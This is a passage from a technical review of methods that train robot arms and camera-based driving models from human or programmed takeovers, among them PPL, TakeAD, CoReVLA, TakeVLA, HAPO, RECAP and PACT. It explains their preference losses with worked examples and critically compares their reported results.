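| HACO | 2,900 | 48% | 77,000 | 15% |
| Supervisor acting alone | – | 84% | – | 60% |

In Table Wiping, PPL needed less than a tenth of the corrections that PVP did and half the total training steps (2,000 instead of 4,000). In Nut Assembly, it succeeded more often but saved almost no supervision. All the methods in the table trained for 200,000 steps on that task, and the supervisor controlled the arm for about a quarter of PPL's steps. In the noise tests, PPL kept its lead in Table Wiping with noise of up to a quarter of the state's size, but in Nut Assembly only up to an eighth. Grasping the ring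 requires precise alignment, so a small error in a predicted state may call for a different correction.

EIL did nearly as well as PVP in Table Wiping, so its failure in the driving test doesn't mean that it fails everywhere.

Cai and colleagues name two main limitations. All their experiments took place in simulation, and PPL assumes that the expert always knows the best correction and performs it accurately. This assumption is a serious limitation because PPL copies each correction to predicted future states, so with a horizon of 4, one clumsy movement produces five bad preference pairs.

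The PPL project page nevertheless describes the method as robust to imperfect experts. PPL did learn successfully from programmed experts that failed 16 to 40 per cent of the time on their own. But the robustness tests varied the forecast and the horizon, not the quality of the corrections, so they do not show how quickly PPL deteriorates as the expert gets worse.

### Preference pairs without copying

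If a robot plans several steps ahead, one can compare its plan with what the human went on to do, instead of copying a single action. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) studied 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot. The method lines up the planned and corrected paths at 30 matching points and treats the corrected path as better at each one. On the S-shaped road, the driver's later turn to the right would count as the preferred behaviour at that point.

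Wang and Fitzgerald also drew pairs from the lead-up to the takeover, which PPL leaves out. One version assumes the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse until the person steps in, and another assumes it improves to a peak before it gets worse. The pairs from after the takeover were particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, while those from before it were better for forecasting corrections. A model that used both kinds of pairs performed well on both tasks, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Wang and Fitzgerald tested how well the model explained human behaviour, but did not train a robot to act on it.

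Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, applied a similar idea to training a real robot arm. Their method, PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), gives the operator a headset that shows the gripper's planned path overlaid on the real workspace. Every half second, the policy plans its next 30 actions, which take 1.5 seconds to carry out.

The policy keeps planning while the operator is in control. PHIL treats each of these plans as rejected, except the last one before the operator lets go, which it assumes the operator found acceptable. It pairs each rejected plan with the 30 actions the robot carried out from the same moment. Both the plan and the actions start from a state the robot actually reached.

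Jiang and colleagues tested the display and the loss separately, which the driving experiments with people had not done. In the *reactive* condition, the operator watched the robot without a headset, and in the *preview* condition, the operator saw its plans. For each kind of data, the researchers trained one policy by cloning the corrections, as in HG-DAgger, and another with the preference loss. Another dataset combined three reactive episodes with two preview episodes. The table gives success rates over 25 trials, so each trial counts for 4 percentage points.

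| Task | Cloning, reactive | Cloning, preview | Cloning, mixed | Preference, reactive | Preference, preview | Preference, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a banana | 56% | 56% | 60% | 48% | 56% | 16% |
| Fold a towel | 48% | 40% | 52% | 36% | 68% | 20% |
| Put a carrot in a pot | 24% | 28% | 36% | 24% | 52% | 0% |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% | 60% | 16% | 40% | 12% |
| Average | 37% | 40% | 52% | 31% | 54% | 12% |

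The preview made little difference to cloning on average. On the same preview data, the preference loss raised success on three tasks and left it unchanged on the fourth, although the gain on the lemon task was a single trial. This supports PPL's finding that the rejected action is valuable, here on a physical robot and without copied corrections.

With reactive data, however, the preference loss did slightly worse than cloning. A late correction often begins by undoing an error, such as by backing away from an object, and policies can learn to make these movements when nothing has gone wrong. In a separate count over 120 successful attempts with each kind of data, policies cloned from reactive corrections made 214 unnecessary recovery movements, while those cloned from preview corrections made 21.

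The mixed data produced the best cloned policy on every task but the worst preference-trained one. On average, cloning with mixed data was about as successful as the preference loss with preview data, and it needed no record of what the robot would have done. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the benefit of mixing depends on the training objective, but they do not explain why the preference loss failed so badly. Each mixed set contained only five episodes, so the failure may not recur with more data. If it does, it would limit the method in ordinary use, because even a supervisor with a good preview will sometimes notice a problem too late.

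## TakeAD, CoReVLA and TakeVLA: training camera-based driving models on takeovers

PPL's copied pairs are hard to use with large driving models, which take camera images as input and would need a predicted image for each pair. TakeAD, CoReVLA and TakeVLA avoid this by training on images recorded during the drive. All three start with a model already trained on a large set of driving data and use takeovers to correct its weaknesses.

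### TakeAD: a program takes the wheel

In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model that drives in the CARLA simulator using six cameras. One part of the model picks a path from a list of 4,096, and another picks from a few preset values for throttle, brake and steering. The car averages the throttle and steering from the two parts, and brakes if either part signals braking.

Liu and colleagues used a rule-based driving program, PDM-Lite, instead of a person to supervise the model. PDM-Lite ran in the background and read the map, the traffic signs and the exact movements of other road users directly from the simulator. It took over for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed from the model's by more than 0.2. The researchers discarded the few takeovers in which PDM-Lite itself crashed, left the route or got stuck.

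They collected takeovers on the types of route where the model drove worst, gathering between 5,800 and 8,600 samples per round. In each round, the model first learned to imitate the expert from the original demonstrations and all takeovers collected so far. It then trained on preference pairs from only the latest round's takeovers, with the expert's action as the preferred option and the action the model currently ranked highest as the rejected one.

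### Pairs that change as the model learns

The model learns from the pairs through a version of the SimPO loss. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) introduced this loss for language models to fix a mismatch in DPO, which scores an option by how much its probability has risen relative to a reference model. Suppose the reference model gives "straight" a probability of 80 per cent and "left" 10 per cent, and training changes these to 60 and 30. DPO scores "left" higher because its probability has tripled while that of "straight" has fallen. But "straight" remains more probable, so a car that carries out its most probable action would still drive into the obstacle.

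SimPO has no reference model and scores options by their current probability:

loss = −log sigmoid((β/|a_h|) log π(a_h | s) − (β/|a_n|) log π(a_n | s) − m).

Here |a| is the length of an option in tokens, the units of text a language model produces. Dividing by it keeps long options from scoring badly just because they contain more tokens. The margin m is the amount by which the preferred option's score should exceed the other's. If both lengths are 1 and m is 0, the formula becomes the basic pairwise loss.

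In TakeAD, every action is a single choice from a list, so both lengths are 1. Liu and colleagues set β and m to 0.1 and add a constant, log sigmoid(−m), so that the lowest possible loss is 0. Updates stop once the model ranks the expert's action first, because the pair then contains the same action twice and, as in PPL, has no effect. Liu and colleagues say the constant prevents these unnecessary updates, but a constant doesn't change the direction or size of an update.

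If the model gives "straight" a probability of 60 per cent and "left" 6 per cent, and the expert steers left, the loss is about 0.13. It falls to 0 as the two probabilities become equal. If a third action becomes the most probable, it replaces "straight" as the rejected action in the next pair. This avoids the overshooting that fixed pairs can cause. But the expert's action may end up only slightly more probable than the others, so a small change in the image could reverse the choice.

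The margin has little effect in TakeAD. The rejected action is by definition the most probable one, so the preferred action can never lead it by the required amount. With these settings, the margin strengthens each update by only about 4 or 5 per cent for a pair like the one above.

### Imitation and preference training in TakeAD

On the Bench2Drive test routes, which do not overlap with the training routes, the model's driving score rose from 61.82 to 71.39. This score combines the share of each route completed with penalties for infractions. The success rate, which counts only routes completed on time without a violation, rose from 25 to 41 per cent. On a separate set of tests with hidden hazards, scores rose from 68 to 77. Gains stopped after the fourth round, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the original model's inability to tell whether the traffic lights it detected were red or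 green.

They also tested the two training stages separately. The scores suggest that these tests used a single round.

| Training on takeovers | Driving score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.82 | 25.4% |
| Imitation only | 63.64 | 29.8% |
| Preference pairs only | 63.44 | 33.2% |
| Both, for choosing paths only | 64.36 | 33.2% |
| Both, for choosing controls only | 65.19 | 34.1% |
| Both, for paths and controls | 65.85 | 34.9% |

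Each stage helped on its own, and combining them worked best. With preference training alone, the model succeeded on about seven more of the 220 routes than with imitation alone, although the driving scores were nearly the same. Liu and colleagues explain that imitation makes the expert's action more likely without suppressing the mistake, and that preference training works better on a model that has already partly learned to recover.

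However, the imitation stage made one pass through a mix of takeovers and ordinary demonstrations, while the preference stage made ten passes through the latest takeovers alone. Imitating those same takeovers for ten passes might have closed part of the gap, so the comparison is weaker evidence for the value of the rejected action than PPL's ablations are.

Some of the improvement may also come from a change of teacher. The original model learned from Think2Drive, another program with access to the simulator's internal state, so the takeovers also introduced PDM-Lite's style of driving.

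### CoReVLA: people in a virtual-reality headset

In *CoReVLA*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025) collected takeovers from human drivers. They started with a general vision-language model with seven billion parameters, trained it on questions and answers about driving scenes, then let it drive in a simulator. When the model crashed or got stuck, they replayed the scene to a safety driver who wore a virtual-reality headset and could take over with real controls. They recorded the camera images, where the driver was looking, what the driver did and what the model had been about to do.

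This is closer to ordinary supervision than a program with perfect information is, but the replays contained only scenes in which the model had already failed. A driver who sees one difficult scene after another has good reason to be alert, but on a real road might supervise hours of uneventful driving before anything went wrong.

In one example, a pedestrian stepped out from behind roadside vegetation. The original model had accelerated on what appeared to be a clear road and hit the pedestrian. The safety driver slowed down on reaching the vegetation, watched the roadside and had time to brake. After training, the model also slowed down in a Bench2Drive scene where a stopped vehicle hid a pedestrian.

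Fang and colleagues trained the model on preference pairs in which the driver's behaviour was preferred to the model's. They call the method DPO, although the main loss in the paper uses a reference model only in an optional penalty for moving away from it. The printed loss also applies the sigmoid function twice, which is probably a mistake. If the code did the same, the loss could never fall below 0.31, however strongly the model preferred the driver's action.

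On Dev10, a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, preference training raised the driving score from 53.26 to 72.18 and the success rate from 20 to 50 per cent, or from two routes to five. Fang and colleagues compare the new score with 64.22 for the best earlier method, but most earlier methods were tested on all 220 Bench2Drive routes. The comparison before and after training is fairer, though it doesn't show whether imitating the same takeovers would have worked as well.

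The trained model was also too cautious in some situations. Fang and colleagues report on the project page that it braked hard at the slightest sign that a neighbouring car might enter its lane. They compare this to post-traumatic stress and suggest that the training data contained too many dangerous scenes. This explanation is plausible, because if preference training covers only emergencies, it includes no examples of when braking is unnecessary. The model also scored zero on giving way to other vehicles, and in one case failed to yield to an emergency vehicle behind it. With so few test routes, that zero may come from a single failure.

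### TakeVLA: a warning one second earlier

*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu et al., 2026), the TakeVLA paper, raises two objections to TakeAD, CoReVLA and PPL. The first is that training starts at the takeover, so the model learns to escape danger but not to keep a safe distance from it. The second is that preference pairs only teach the model to favour actions someone has already demonstrated, without letting it try others.

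TakeVLA builds on SimLingo, a vision-language-action model with one front camera. SimLingo first produces a short sentence about what to do and why, then a path and a speed that depend on that sentence. The supervisor is again PDM-Lite, which also supplied about 3.1 million frames of demonstrations for the original model. It takes control for 2.5 seconds in any of three situations:

- The expert would slow down behind another vehicle, but the model has not responded for half a second.
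- The car will collide within one second if everything keeps moving at its present speed.
- The car is stuck in dense traffic because it missed chances to change lane.

Because the program records which rule caused the takeover, Gao and colleagues can label it with a reason. They replace mild labels with more urgent ones, so "Decelerate to stay behind" becomes "Stop now to avoid a collision". They also apply these labels to the second before the takeover. The expert had not yet acted then, so there is no correct steering or braking to copy, and the model trains only on the label. Since its driving depends on the label it produces, learning to produce the warning earlier should also make it brake earlier.

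In this method, the label describes what the model should have noticed, and the link between words and driving supplies the action. Unlike Expert Intervention Learning, it doesn't have to mark the model's last actions as bad. Because the method depends on how reliably the model drives according to its own sentence, the researchers kept training that link with SimLingo's existing exercises.

The model performed best when 20 per cent of its training samples came from takeovers and warnings. Performance declined as that share increased and was worst when the model trained only on these samples, which fits Fang and colleagues' explanation for CoReVLA's nervous braking.

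### Trying alternatives in a reconstructed scene

To let the model explore, Gao and colleagues rebuild each takeover scene as a simple two-second simulation, in a procedure they call Scenario Dreaming. Other road users repeat their recorded movements. The model produces eight alternative outputs, and the simulation calculates where each would take the car. At every step, the reward is

−(distance from the expert's path) − 30 if the car overlaps another road user.

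Later steps count for slightly less. Training makes an output more likely if its total reward is above the average for the eight, and less likely if it is below. Suppose six outputs each have a total reward of −5, and two lead to a crash and have −45. The average is −15 and the standard deviation is about 17. Dividing each output's difference from the average by the standard deviation gives the six a score of about +0.6 and the two about −1.7. This comparison within a group, called Group Relative Policy Optimization, does not require a critic. A further penalty keeps the model close to the version from the previous stage.

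The exploration is limited because the model isn't rewarded for finding a better path than the expert's. As long as the expert avoids a collision, the highest possible reward is 0, which the car earns by following the expert's path exactly. The model can still discover which sentences lead to that path.

After three rounds, TakeVLA's driving score was 89.72, 4.93 above SimLingo's. *Time-to-collision* is the distance to a road user ahead divided by the speed at which the car is closing in. Its average over all road users encountered increased by 11.76 per cent. The table shows what each part contributed in the first round, followed by the final result.

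| Training | Driving score | Success | Time-to-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, without takeovers | 84.79 | 64.8% | 7.23 s |
| Imitating the takeovers | 86.22 | 68.5% | 7.56 s |
| With more urgent labels | 86.73 | 68.0% | 7.53 s |
| With warnings before the takeover | 87.25 | 68.4% | 7.99 s |
| With Scenario Dreaming | 87.79 | 68.8% | 8.16 s |
| All parts, after three rounds | 89.72 | 73.7% | 8.08 s |

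Imitating the takeovers accounts for nearly half of the first round's gain in driving score and almost all of its gain in success. The warnings had their clearest effect on time-to-collision, as Gao and colleagues intended. The final model's speed relative to surrounding traffic was almost the same as SimLingo's, so slower driving alone does not explain the improvement. But the average time-to-collision over all road users can rise while a few dangerously close encounters remain.

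The table gives no measure of spread for the driving scores. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) trained several driving models three times each, and the standard deviations of their Bench2Drive driving scores were about 0.3 to 0.7 points. Differences of about half a point in the table could therefore be chance, but the overall gain of 4.93 points is much too large for that.

The evidence for exploration is especially weak. The model scored 87.25 without Scenario Dreaming, 87.22 with it using only the distance reward, and 87.28 using only the collision reward. The score improved only when both rewards were used, by about half a point. None of these tests trained the same model on preference pairs, so they do not show whether exploration works better than the preference training it was meant to replace.

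TakeVLA also reduced the need for a common workaround, a rule that makes the car creep forward after standing still for a long time. Without that rule, TakeVLA scored 86.44 and SimLingo 79.19. The takeovers for missed lane changes probably helped, because they taught the model when to start moving again.

### What PDM-Lite's takeovers reveal

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people usually provide takeovers, but they chose PDM-Lite because it is consistent and can supply large amounts of data. A takeover by PDM-Lite shows how a program with privileged information ranks two actions, so it is evidence about human preferences only where a person would have made the same choice.

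Suppose one parked van in twenty hides a pedestrian who is about to step out, and the camera image is the same every time. PDM-Lite brakes for the pedestrian and drives past the other nineteen vans at normal speed. A careful human, who can't see behind any of them, would slow down a little for all twenty. PDM-Lite never demonstrates this caution, and its one takeover teaches the model to prefer braking when the image shows no reason to brake. In TakeAD's preference stage, the nineteen uneventful drives would produce no pairs to offset this, though the imitation stage does include ordinary driving.

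Nguyen and colleagues measured how much this kind of mismatch matters for demonstrations. They changed PDM-Lite so that it ignored road users outside the camera's view, drove more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and left more room for oncoming traffic when turning. They trained the same driving model on equal amounts of data from each version. On routes of about two kilometres, the model's driving score rose from 22.5 with the original PDM-Lite to 34.1 with the modified one, even though the modified PDM-Lite drove no better than the original. The gain on Bench2Drive's short routes was only 1.4 points. They did not test takeovers, but a takeover by the original PDM-Lite relies on the same information that the camera-based model lacks.

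Their improved model, TFv6, learned from demonstrations without any takeovers. It scored 95.2 on Bench2Drive with cameras, laser and radar, and 91.6 with cameras alone, so imitation had already achieved a higher score than TakeVLA's 89.72. However, both versions of TFv6 had more sensor information than SimLingo's single front camera provides. The camera-only version had a view in all directions, and the best version combined a wide front view with laser and radar. Gao and colleagues suspect that the expert's extra information explains why time-to-collision stopped improving after the first round.

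PDM-Lite also takes over for different reasons than a driver does. TakeAD's steering rule can trigger a takeover when the model has only chosen a different safe path, which most passengers would tolerate. PDM-Lite responds as soon as a rule applies, whereas people step in at less predictable times, sometimes only after progress has stalled. TakeVLA's one-second warning therefore starts a known interval before a rule applies. If a distracted driver were taking over instead, that second might begin when the danger was already obvious.

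### Takeovers on real roads

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) suggests which parts of these methods work with human takeovers. It used ordinary driving logs with 11,162 takeovers by drivers and safety testers in production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The vehicles had laser scanners as well as cameras. Navigation mistakes and lane changes accounted for more than two thirds of the takeovers, and avoiding obstacles for 22 per cent.

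Ren and colleagues assume that some drivers reacted late and others stepped in needlessly. For each moment before a takeover, they create alternative paths by shifting the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier and by varying the model's own plans. A separate network, the *scorer*, learns to rank these paths. The driving model then trains on the highest-ranked path, but only in the six seconds before a takeover and only if that path scores clearly higher than the one actually driven.

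The researchers tested the model in 587 difficult traffic scenes reconstructed from other real drives. Before this training, it succeeded in 70.9 per cent of them. Imitating the recorded drives raised this to 75.3 per cent, so imitation helps with real drivers too. The new method, which corrects for the drivers' timing, raised it to 81.6 per cent.

In a separate comparison, letting the corrections start up to 2.5 seconds earlier, rather than up to 1.5, raised the success rate from 75.9 to 81.5 per cent. This fits the idea that many drivers should have acted at least two seconds sooner, although the wider range of shifts also gave the scorer more paths to choose from. Moving a correction has risks similar to copying one in PPL. On a sharp bend, some of the shifted paths left the road, so the scorer needed other options.

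Ren and colleagues found no benefit from training the scorer with preference pairs similar to TakeAD's. The final success rate was 76.3 per cent, compared with 77.2 per cent without any preference training. The pairs treated the recorded path as the preferred one, even when it included a late correction. Their own method lowers the score of the recorded path relative to the average alternative, without marking any particular alternative as better, and reached 81.4 per cent. TakeAD applies its pairs to the driving model, and only after the expert has taken control, so this comparison does not test it directly.

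TakeAD's practice of updating the rejected action should work with human logs, since it only requires running the latest model on the recorded images. TakeVLA's labels are harder to reproduce because a driver does not record which rule led to the takeover. Ren and colleagues' scorer does not solve that problem, because it counts every takeover as evidence against the driving before it, even when the car had done nothing wrong.

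## HAPO, π*0.6 and PACT: learning from corrections to robot arms

Takeovers are harder to interpret on a robot arm than in a car. A car has one lane to stay in, but an arm can often pick up an object from either side. An operator who prefers the left may correct a robot that was about to succeed from the right. The log then contains two different good actions for similar situations.

Contact with objects also leaves little room for error. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to push a memory card into a motherboard slot. Slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and too little leaves it half inserted.

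The controls are also awkward. A driver has a wheel and pedals, but the operators in most of these experiments moved and turned the gripper with a SpaceMouse, a type of 3D mouse. Some movements are too fast to correct, so Luo, Xu and colleagues used 30 demonstrations and no corrections to teach an arm to whip one block out of a Jenga tower.

Manipulation has the advantage that most tasks have a clear end. The card is either in the slot or not, so a method can combine takeovers with a record of which attempts succeeded.

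### Sirius: copy the corrections, skip the lead-up

The simplest way to use corrections is to copy them more often than anything else. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called Sirius, which sorts the log into four classes and weights each step by its class's intended share of the training data divided by its actual share. After weighting, corrections always make up half of the training data, and the 15 steps before a takeover get zero weight. The table shows the resulting weights for an invented log.

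| Class | Share of the log | Share of training | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Corrections | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Last 15 steps before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot steps | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

Expert Intervention Learning's window is equally long, but Sirius's matches the operator's average reaction time of about two seconds, not the planner's range.

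After three rounds of supervised work and retraining, Sirius had a success rate 8 per cent higher than the best earlier methods in simulation and 27 per cent higher on a real arm. The real tasks were fitting gears onto shafts and packing a coffee pod. Those results come from one training run per method and 32 trials, with a single operator for each task. In simulation, performance was best when corrections made up half of the training data, and it fell when the moments before a takeover were treated as ordinary robot control.

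Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the same logs, with a reward of 1 for success, 0.25 for human steps and −0.25 for steps before a takeover. It did worse than weighted copying. They suggest the logs were the problem, because the operator rescued every attempt and all of them ended in success. It is hard to train a critic to distinguish good steps from bad ones when they all lead to the same result.

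### HAPO: desirable and undesirable actions

Sirius doesn't train the robot to copy or avoid the steps that led to a takeover. HAPO trains VLA models to avoid them, as Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*. It labels the ten steps before each takeover as undesirable and everything else as desirable, including demonstrations, corrections and the robot's other steps.

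These labels apply to single actions instead of pairs. Xia and colleagues argue that good pairs are hard to obtain because a robot can't undo what it has done and try something else from the same position. Their loss comes from *KTO*, a method for training language models on outputs that people have marked simply as good or bad. Its name refers to Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses. The loss compares the current model, π, with a copy from the start of the training round, π_ref:

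r = log π(a | s) − log π_ref(a | s)

loss for a desirable action = −λ_D · sigmoid(r − z)

loss for an undesirable action = −λ_U · sigmoid(z − r)

Here z is the KL divergence between the two models, and the weights λ_D and λ_U determine how much each action counts. Before training, r and z are both 0, so each loss is −0.5 if the weights are 1. If training doubles the probability of a correction and halves that of an undesirable action, while z rises to 0.1, the losses fall to −0.64 and −0.69 respectively. Because the sigmoid flattens out, pushing either probability further lowers the loss by less and less.

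The model can still propose an action for the state in which the human acted, as in PPL and TakeAD, which weakens the argument against pairing preferred and rejected actions. HAPO's comparison with DPO used the model's predictions with random noise added as the rejected actions, so it doesn't show how DPO would have performed with the model's actual proposals.

### Why action tokens need extra weights

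The models in HAPO's tests produce actions as tokens, each representing a small range of movement. The usual training loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it ignores how far the movements for other likely tokens are from the correct one.

Suppose the correct movement is 10 millimetres to the right. One model gives the token for this movement a probability of 10 per cent and puts most of the rest on 11 millimetres to the right. A second model also gives the correct token 10 per cent but puts most of the rest on 50 millimetres to the left. Both have a loss of 2.30, although the first would probably complete the task and the second would not.

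HAPO therefore converts the model's prediction back into a movement and measures its distance from the recorded one. Dividing each distance by the total for the training batch gives w, and the weights are

λ_D = 1 − exp(−β_D · w) and λ_U = exp(−β_U · w).

If both β values are 5, a desirable action has a weight of 0.39 when its error is small (w = 0.1) and 0.86 when its error is larger (w = 0.4). For undesirable actions with the same errors, the weights are 0.61 and 0.14. Training therefore concentrates on desirable actions that the model gets badly wrong and undesirable actions that it is still close to repeating.

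This *adaptive reweighting* probably also limits the damage from HAPO's broad definition of "desirable". The model already predicts most of its own ordinary steps accurately, so those steps have small errors and get little weight. If the robot starts to go wrong 15 steps before the takeover, the first five of those steps are wrongly labelled desirable, but this has little effect.

### HAPO's results in simulation and on an arm

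Xia and colleagues fine-tuned the OpenVLA model on 300 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, then collected 50 supervised attempts per task. The next table gives average success rates. *TPO* applies preference training to whole stretches of behaviour, and "DAgger" here means behaviour cloning on the demonstrations and supervised attempts together.

| Method | Four simulated tasks | Simulation, changed conditions | Original tasks after that training | Real arm, usual conditions | Real arm, changed conditions |
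|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before takeovers | 40.5% | 21.3% | 39.3% | 65% | 20% |
| DAgger | 39.0% | 22.7% | 30.7% | 65% | 15% |
| Sirius | 39.5% | 18.7% | 28.0% | – | – |
| DPO | 37.0% | 14.0% | 33.3% | – | – |
| TPO | 41.5% | 19.3% | 35.3% | 75% | 35% |
| KTO | 44.5% | 24.0% | 39.3% | – | – |
| HAPO | 48.0% | 28.0% | 45.3% | 85% | 47% |

Copying the corrections did not help on average, even with Sirius's weights. Xia and colleagues explain that the supervised attempts differ from the demonstrations, and that copying does nothing to stop the model from losing what it had learned. HAPO and KTO limit this forgetting by comparing the model with its earlier version.

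The gain from adaptive reweighting is less certain. The paper reports an average of 43.5 per cent for KTO, but KTO's results on the four tasks average 44.5, which leaves HAPO 3.5 points ahead. Most of that lead comes from a coffee-making task, on which HAPO scored 60 per cent and KTO 48. They tied on two of the other three tasks. With 50 trials per task, such a lead could be due to chance.

The changed conditions were a new target position, a different background and blocks with a wooden texture. They were new to the original model, but the training data for this test included 20 supervised attempts under them, along with 20 demonstrations from the original task. The test therefore measures how well a model adapts from a few examples rather than how well it performs under unseen conditions. Adaptation was limited, since HAPO still succeeded on only 12 per cent of attempts with the wood-textured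 blocks. Its clearer advantage was that it didn't get worse at the original tasks.

The real robot arm had to pick up a square piece and fit it over a stick. It trained on 100 demonstrations and 20 supervised attempts, and each test condition had 20 trials. Under the usual conditions, HAPO succeeded 17 times, compared with 13 for the original model. It also led in each of the three changed conditions. These results are encouraging for a task that requires precision, but the comparison didn't include KTO, so they don't show whether the reweighting mattered.

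HAPO also improved a second token-based model, π0-FAST, from 66 to 75 per cent on average over two simulated tasks. It has not yet been shown to work with models that generate continuous movements, which Xia and colleagues name as its main limitation.

### RECAP: was the action better than expected?

π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) is a VLA model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The pairwise losses in earlier sections are hard to apply to it because it generates continuous movements, whose probabilities are hard to compute. Its training method, RECAP, instead makes the quality of an action part of the model's input.

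RECAP first trains a value function, V, to predict how long the robot will need to finish the task. Each step has a reward of −1, and a failed attempt ends with a large extra penalty. The advantage of an action compares that prediction with what happened over the next 50 steps, or one second:

advantage = reward over the next 50 steps + V(afterwards) − V(before).

Suppose the value function predicts that the task will take another 500 steps. If it predicts 430 one second later, the robot has got 70 steps closer to finishing in 50 steps, and the advantage is −50 − 430 + 500 = 20. If the robot instead crumples the shirt it is folding and the estimate rises to 520, the advantage is −50 − 520 + 500 = −70.

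When the advantage exceeds a threshold, training adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the model's input, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The threshold usually makes about 40 per cent of the robot's own steps positive. The model learns to imitate all the labelled data, good and bad. When deployed, it always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action associated with better-than-expected progress.

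RECAP has no special rule for the steps before a takeover. Its value function can detect a mistake only from the effect on the time to completion. This improves on rewarding success alone, because a mistake adds time even when the operator rescues the attempt.

### Corrections that are always positive

RECAP, though, gives every correction the positive label without using the value function to evaluate it. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct the robot well. Elsewhere in the paper they are less confident, writing that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections or improve finer points such as speed.

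Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) kept the rule of labeling corrections as positive in a revised version of the paper. They say the value function could label the corrections too, but they deliberately chose positive labels, just as DAgger treats the expert's actions as correct. They list the rule among several choices that worked well but may not be the best. Under this rule, if an operator fumbles for two seconds, the model receives 100 steps of it marked as good.

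According to Physical Intelligence, corrections to π*0.6 mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find alone, while the robot's own practice refines the details. The company's announcement of the model (2025) compares this to learning to build boxes, first with a teacher who corrects mistakes and then through practice.

The results are impressive, but it is unclear how much the corrections contributed. *Throughput*, the number of successful attempts per hour, measures speed as well as success.

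| Task | Attempts without takeovers | Attempts with corrections | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up by 50% |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Throughput about doubled |
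| One T-shirt, collar facing up | About 1,000 | 658 | 97% success |

None of the gain on T-shirts and shorts came from corrections. The robot folded almost as fast as the expert, which made it hard for the operator to step in usefully. Corrections may have helped a great deal on the laundry, espresso and box tasks, but there was no comparison with the same model trained without them.

The fifth result is ambiguous because the main text of the 2025 paper says the robot learned to keep the collar up without any intervention data, while the appendix lists 280 and 378 correction episodes for the same experiment. The corrections could therefore explain part of the robot's success.

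The 2026 version adds a test in which the model learned only from demonstrations and corrections. It did worse than the full method on T-shirts and shorts, which shows that practice helped. Amin and colleagues report that the relative value of corrections and practice depends on the task, and that using both generally worked best.

### HIL-SERL: corrections as data for reinforcement learning

RECAP collects a batch of attempts and then retrains the policy. HIL-SERL, by Luo, Xu and colleagues, instead updates the policy while the robot works. A person first records examples of success and failure, which train a classifier to recognise the finished task from camera images. The classifier gives a positive reward when the task is complete and 0 otherwise.

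HIL-SERL uses the same learning algorithm as RLIF, but without a penalty for takeovers. It keeps one buffer for demonstrations and another for experience from training, and draws half of each batch from each buffer. Human corrections go into both buffers, while the robot's own steps go only into the second. Training therefore samples corrections more often, but the critic can still learn that another action works better than the human's.

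After 1.5 hours of training, the policy for the memory-card task reached a 100 per cent success rate, compared with 29 per cent for cloning a similar amount of human data. The policy for threading a timing belt over two pulleys also reached 100 per cent, after six hours, compared with 2 per cent for cloning. The reinforcement-learning policies were also faster. These comparisons show the benefit of reinforcement learning with a task reward, but they don't isolate what the takeovers added. Physical Intelligence describes a related approach for large models, in which a policy learns to edit the action a VLA model proposes and can also train on human interventions.

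HIL-SERL advises operators to avoid long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training, because these inflate the critic's values and make training unstable. Suppose the robot makes a mistake 60 steps before the operator completes the task, and each step discounts the reward by 2 per cent. If the critic doesn't adjust for the takeover, it assigns the mistake a value of 0.98⁶⁰, or about 0.30, although the robot alone would have failed. A similar error taught the HACO agents to drive towards the edge of the road when takeovers carried no penalty.

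### PACT: finding the bad stretch and lowering its value

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, which is designed to correct this inflation. PACT keeps HIL-SERL's networks and reward and changes only the training.

PACT first finds the steps that should get less credit. It trains a *progress model* on 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete. The training mainly assumes that progress rises evenly from 0 at the start of a demonstration to 1 at the end. After an attempt with a takeover, PACT looks for a point where estimated progress falls by more than 0.045 within four steps. The bad segment runs from there until estimated progress has risen three times in a row, or until the takeover if that never happens.

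At the first step of the takeover, PACT records the human's action, a_h, and asks the policy for the action it would have taken, a_n. This pair provides a check on the critic. If the critic gives a_n the higher value, the difference becomes a penalty:

gap = max(0, Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)).

PACT subtracts part of this gap from the critic's training target for each step in the bad segment:

target = r + 0.98 · Q(s′, a′) − ω · gap.

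Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. The weight ω grows from 0.05 at the start of the segment to 1 at the end, because the last steps are more likely to have caused the takeover. If the critic values a_n at 0.60 and a_h at 0.45, the target falls by 0.15 at the last step, 0.03 in the middle and less than 0.01 at the first. Once the critic assigns the human's action a higher value, the gap is 0 and the target is no longer lowered.

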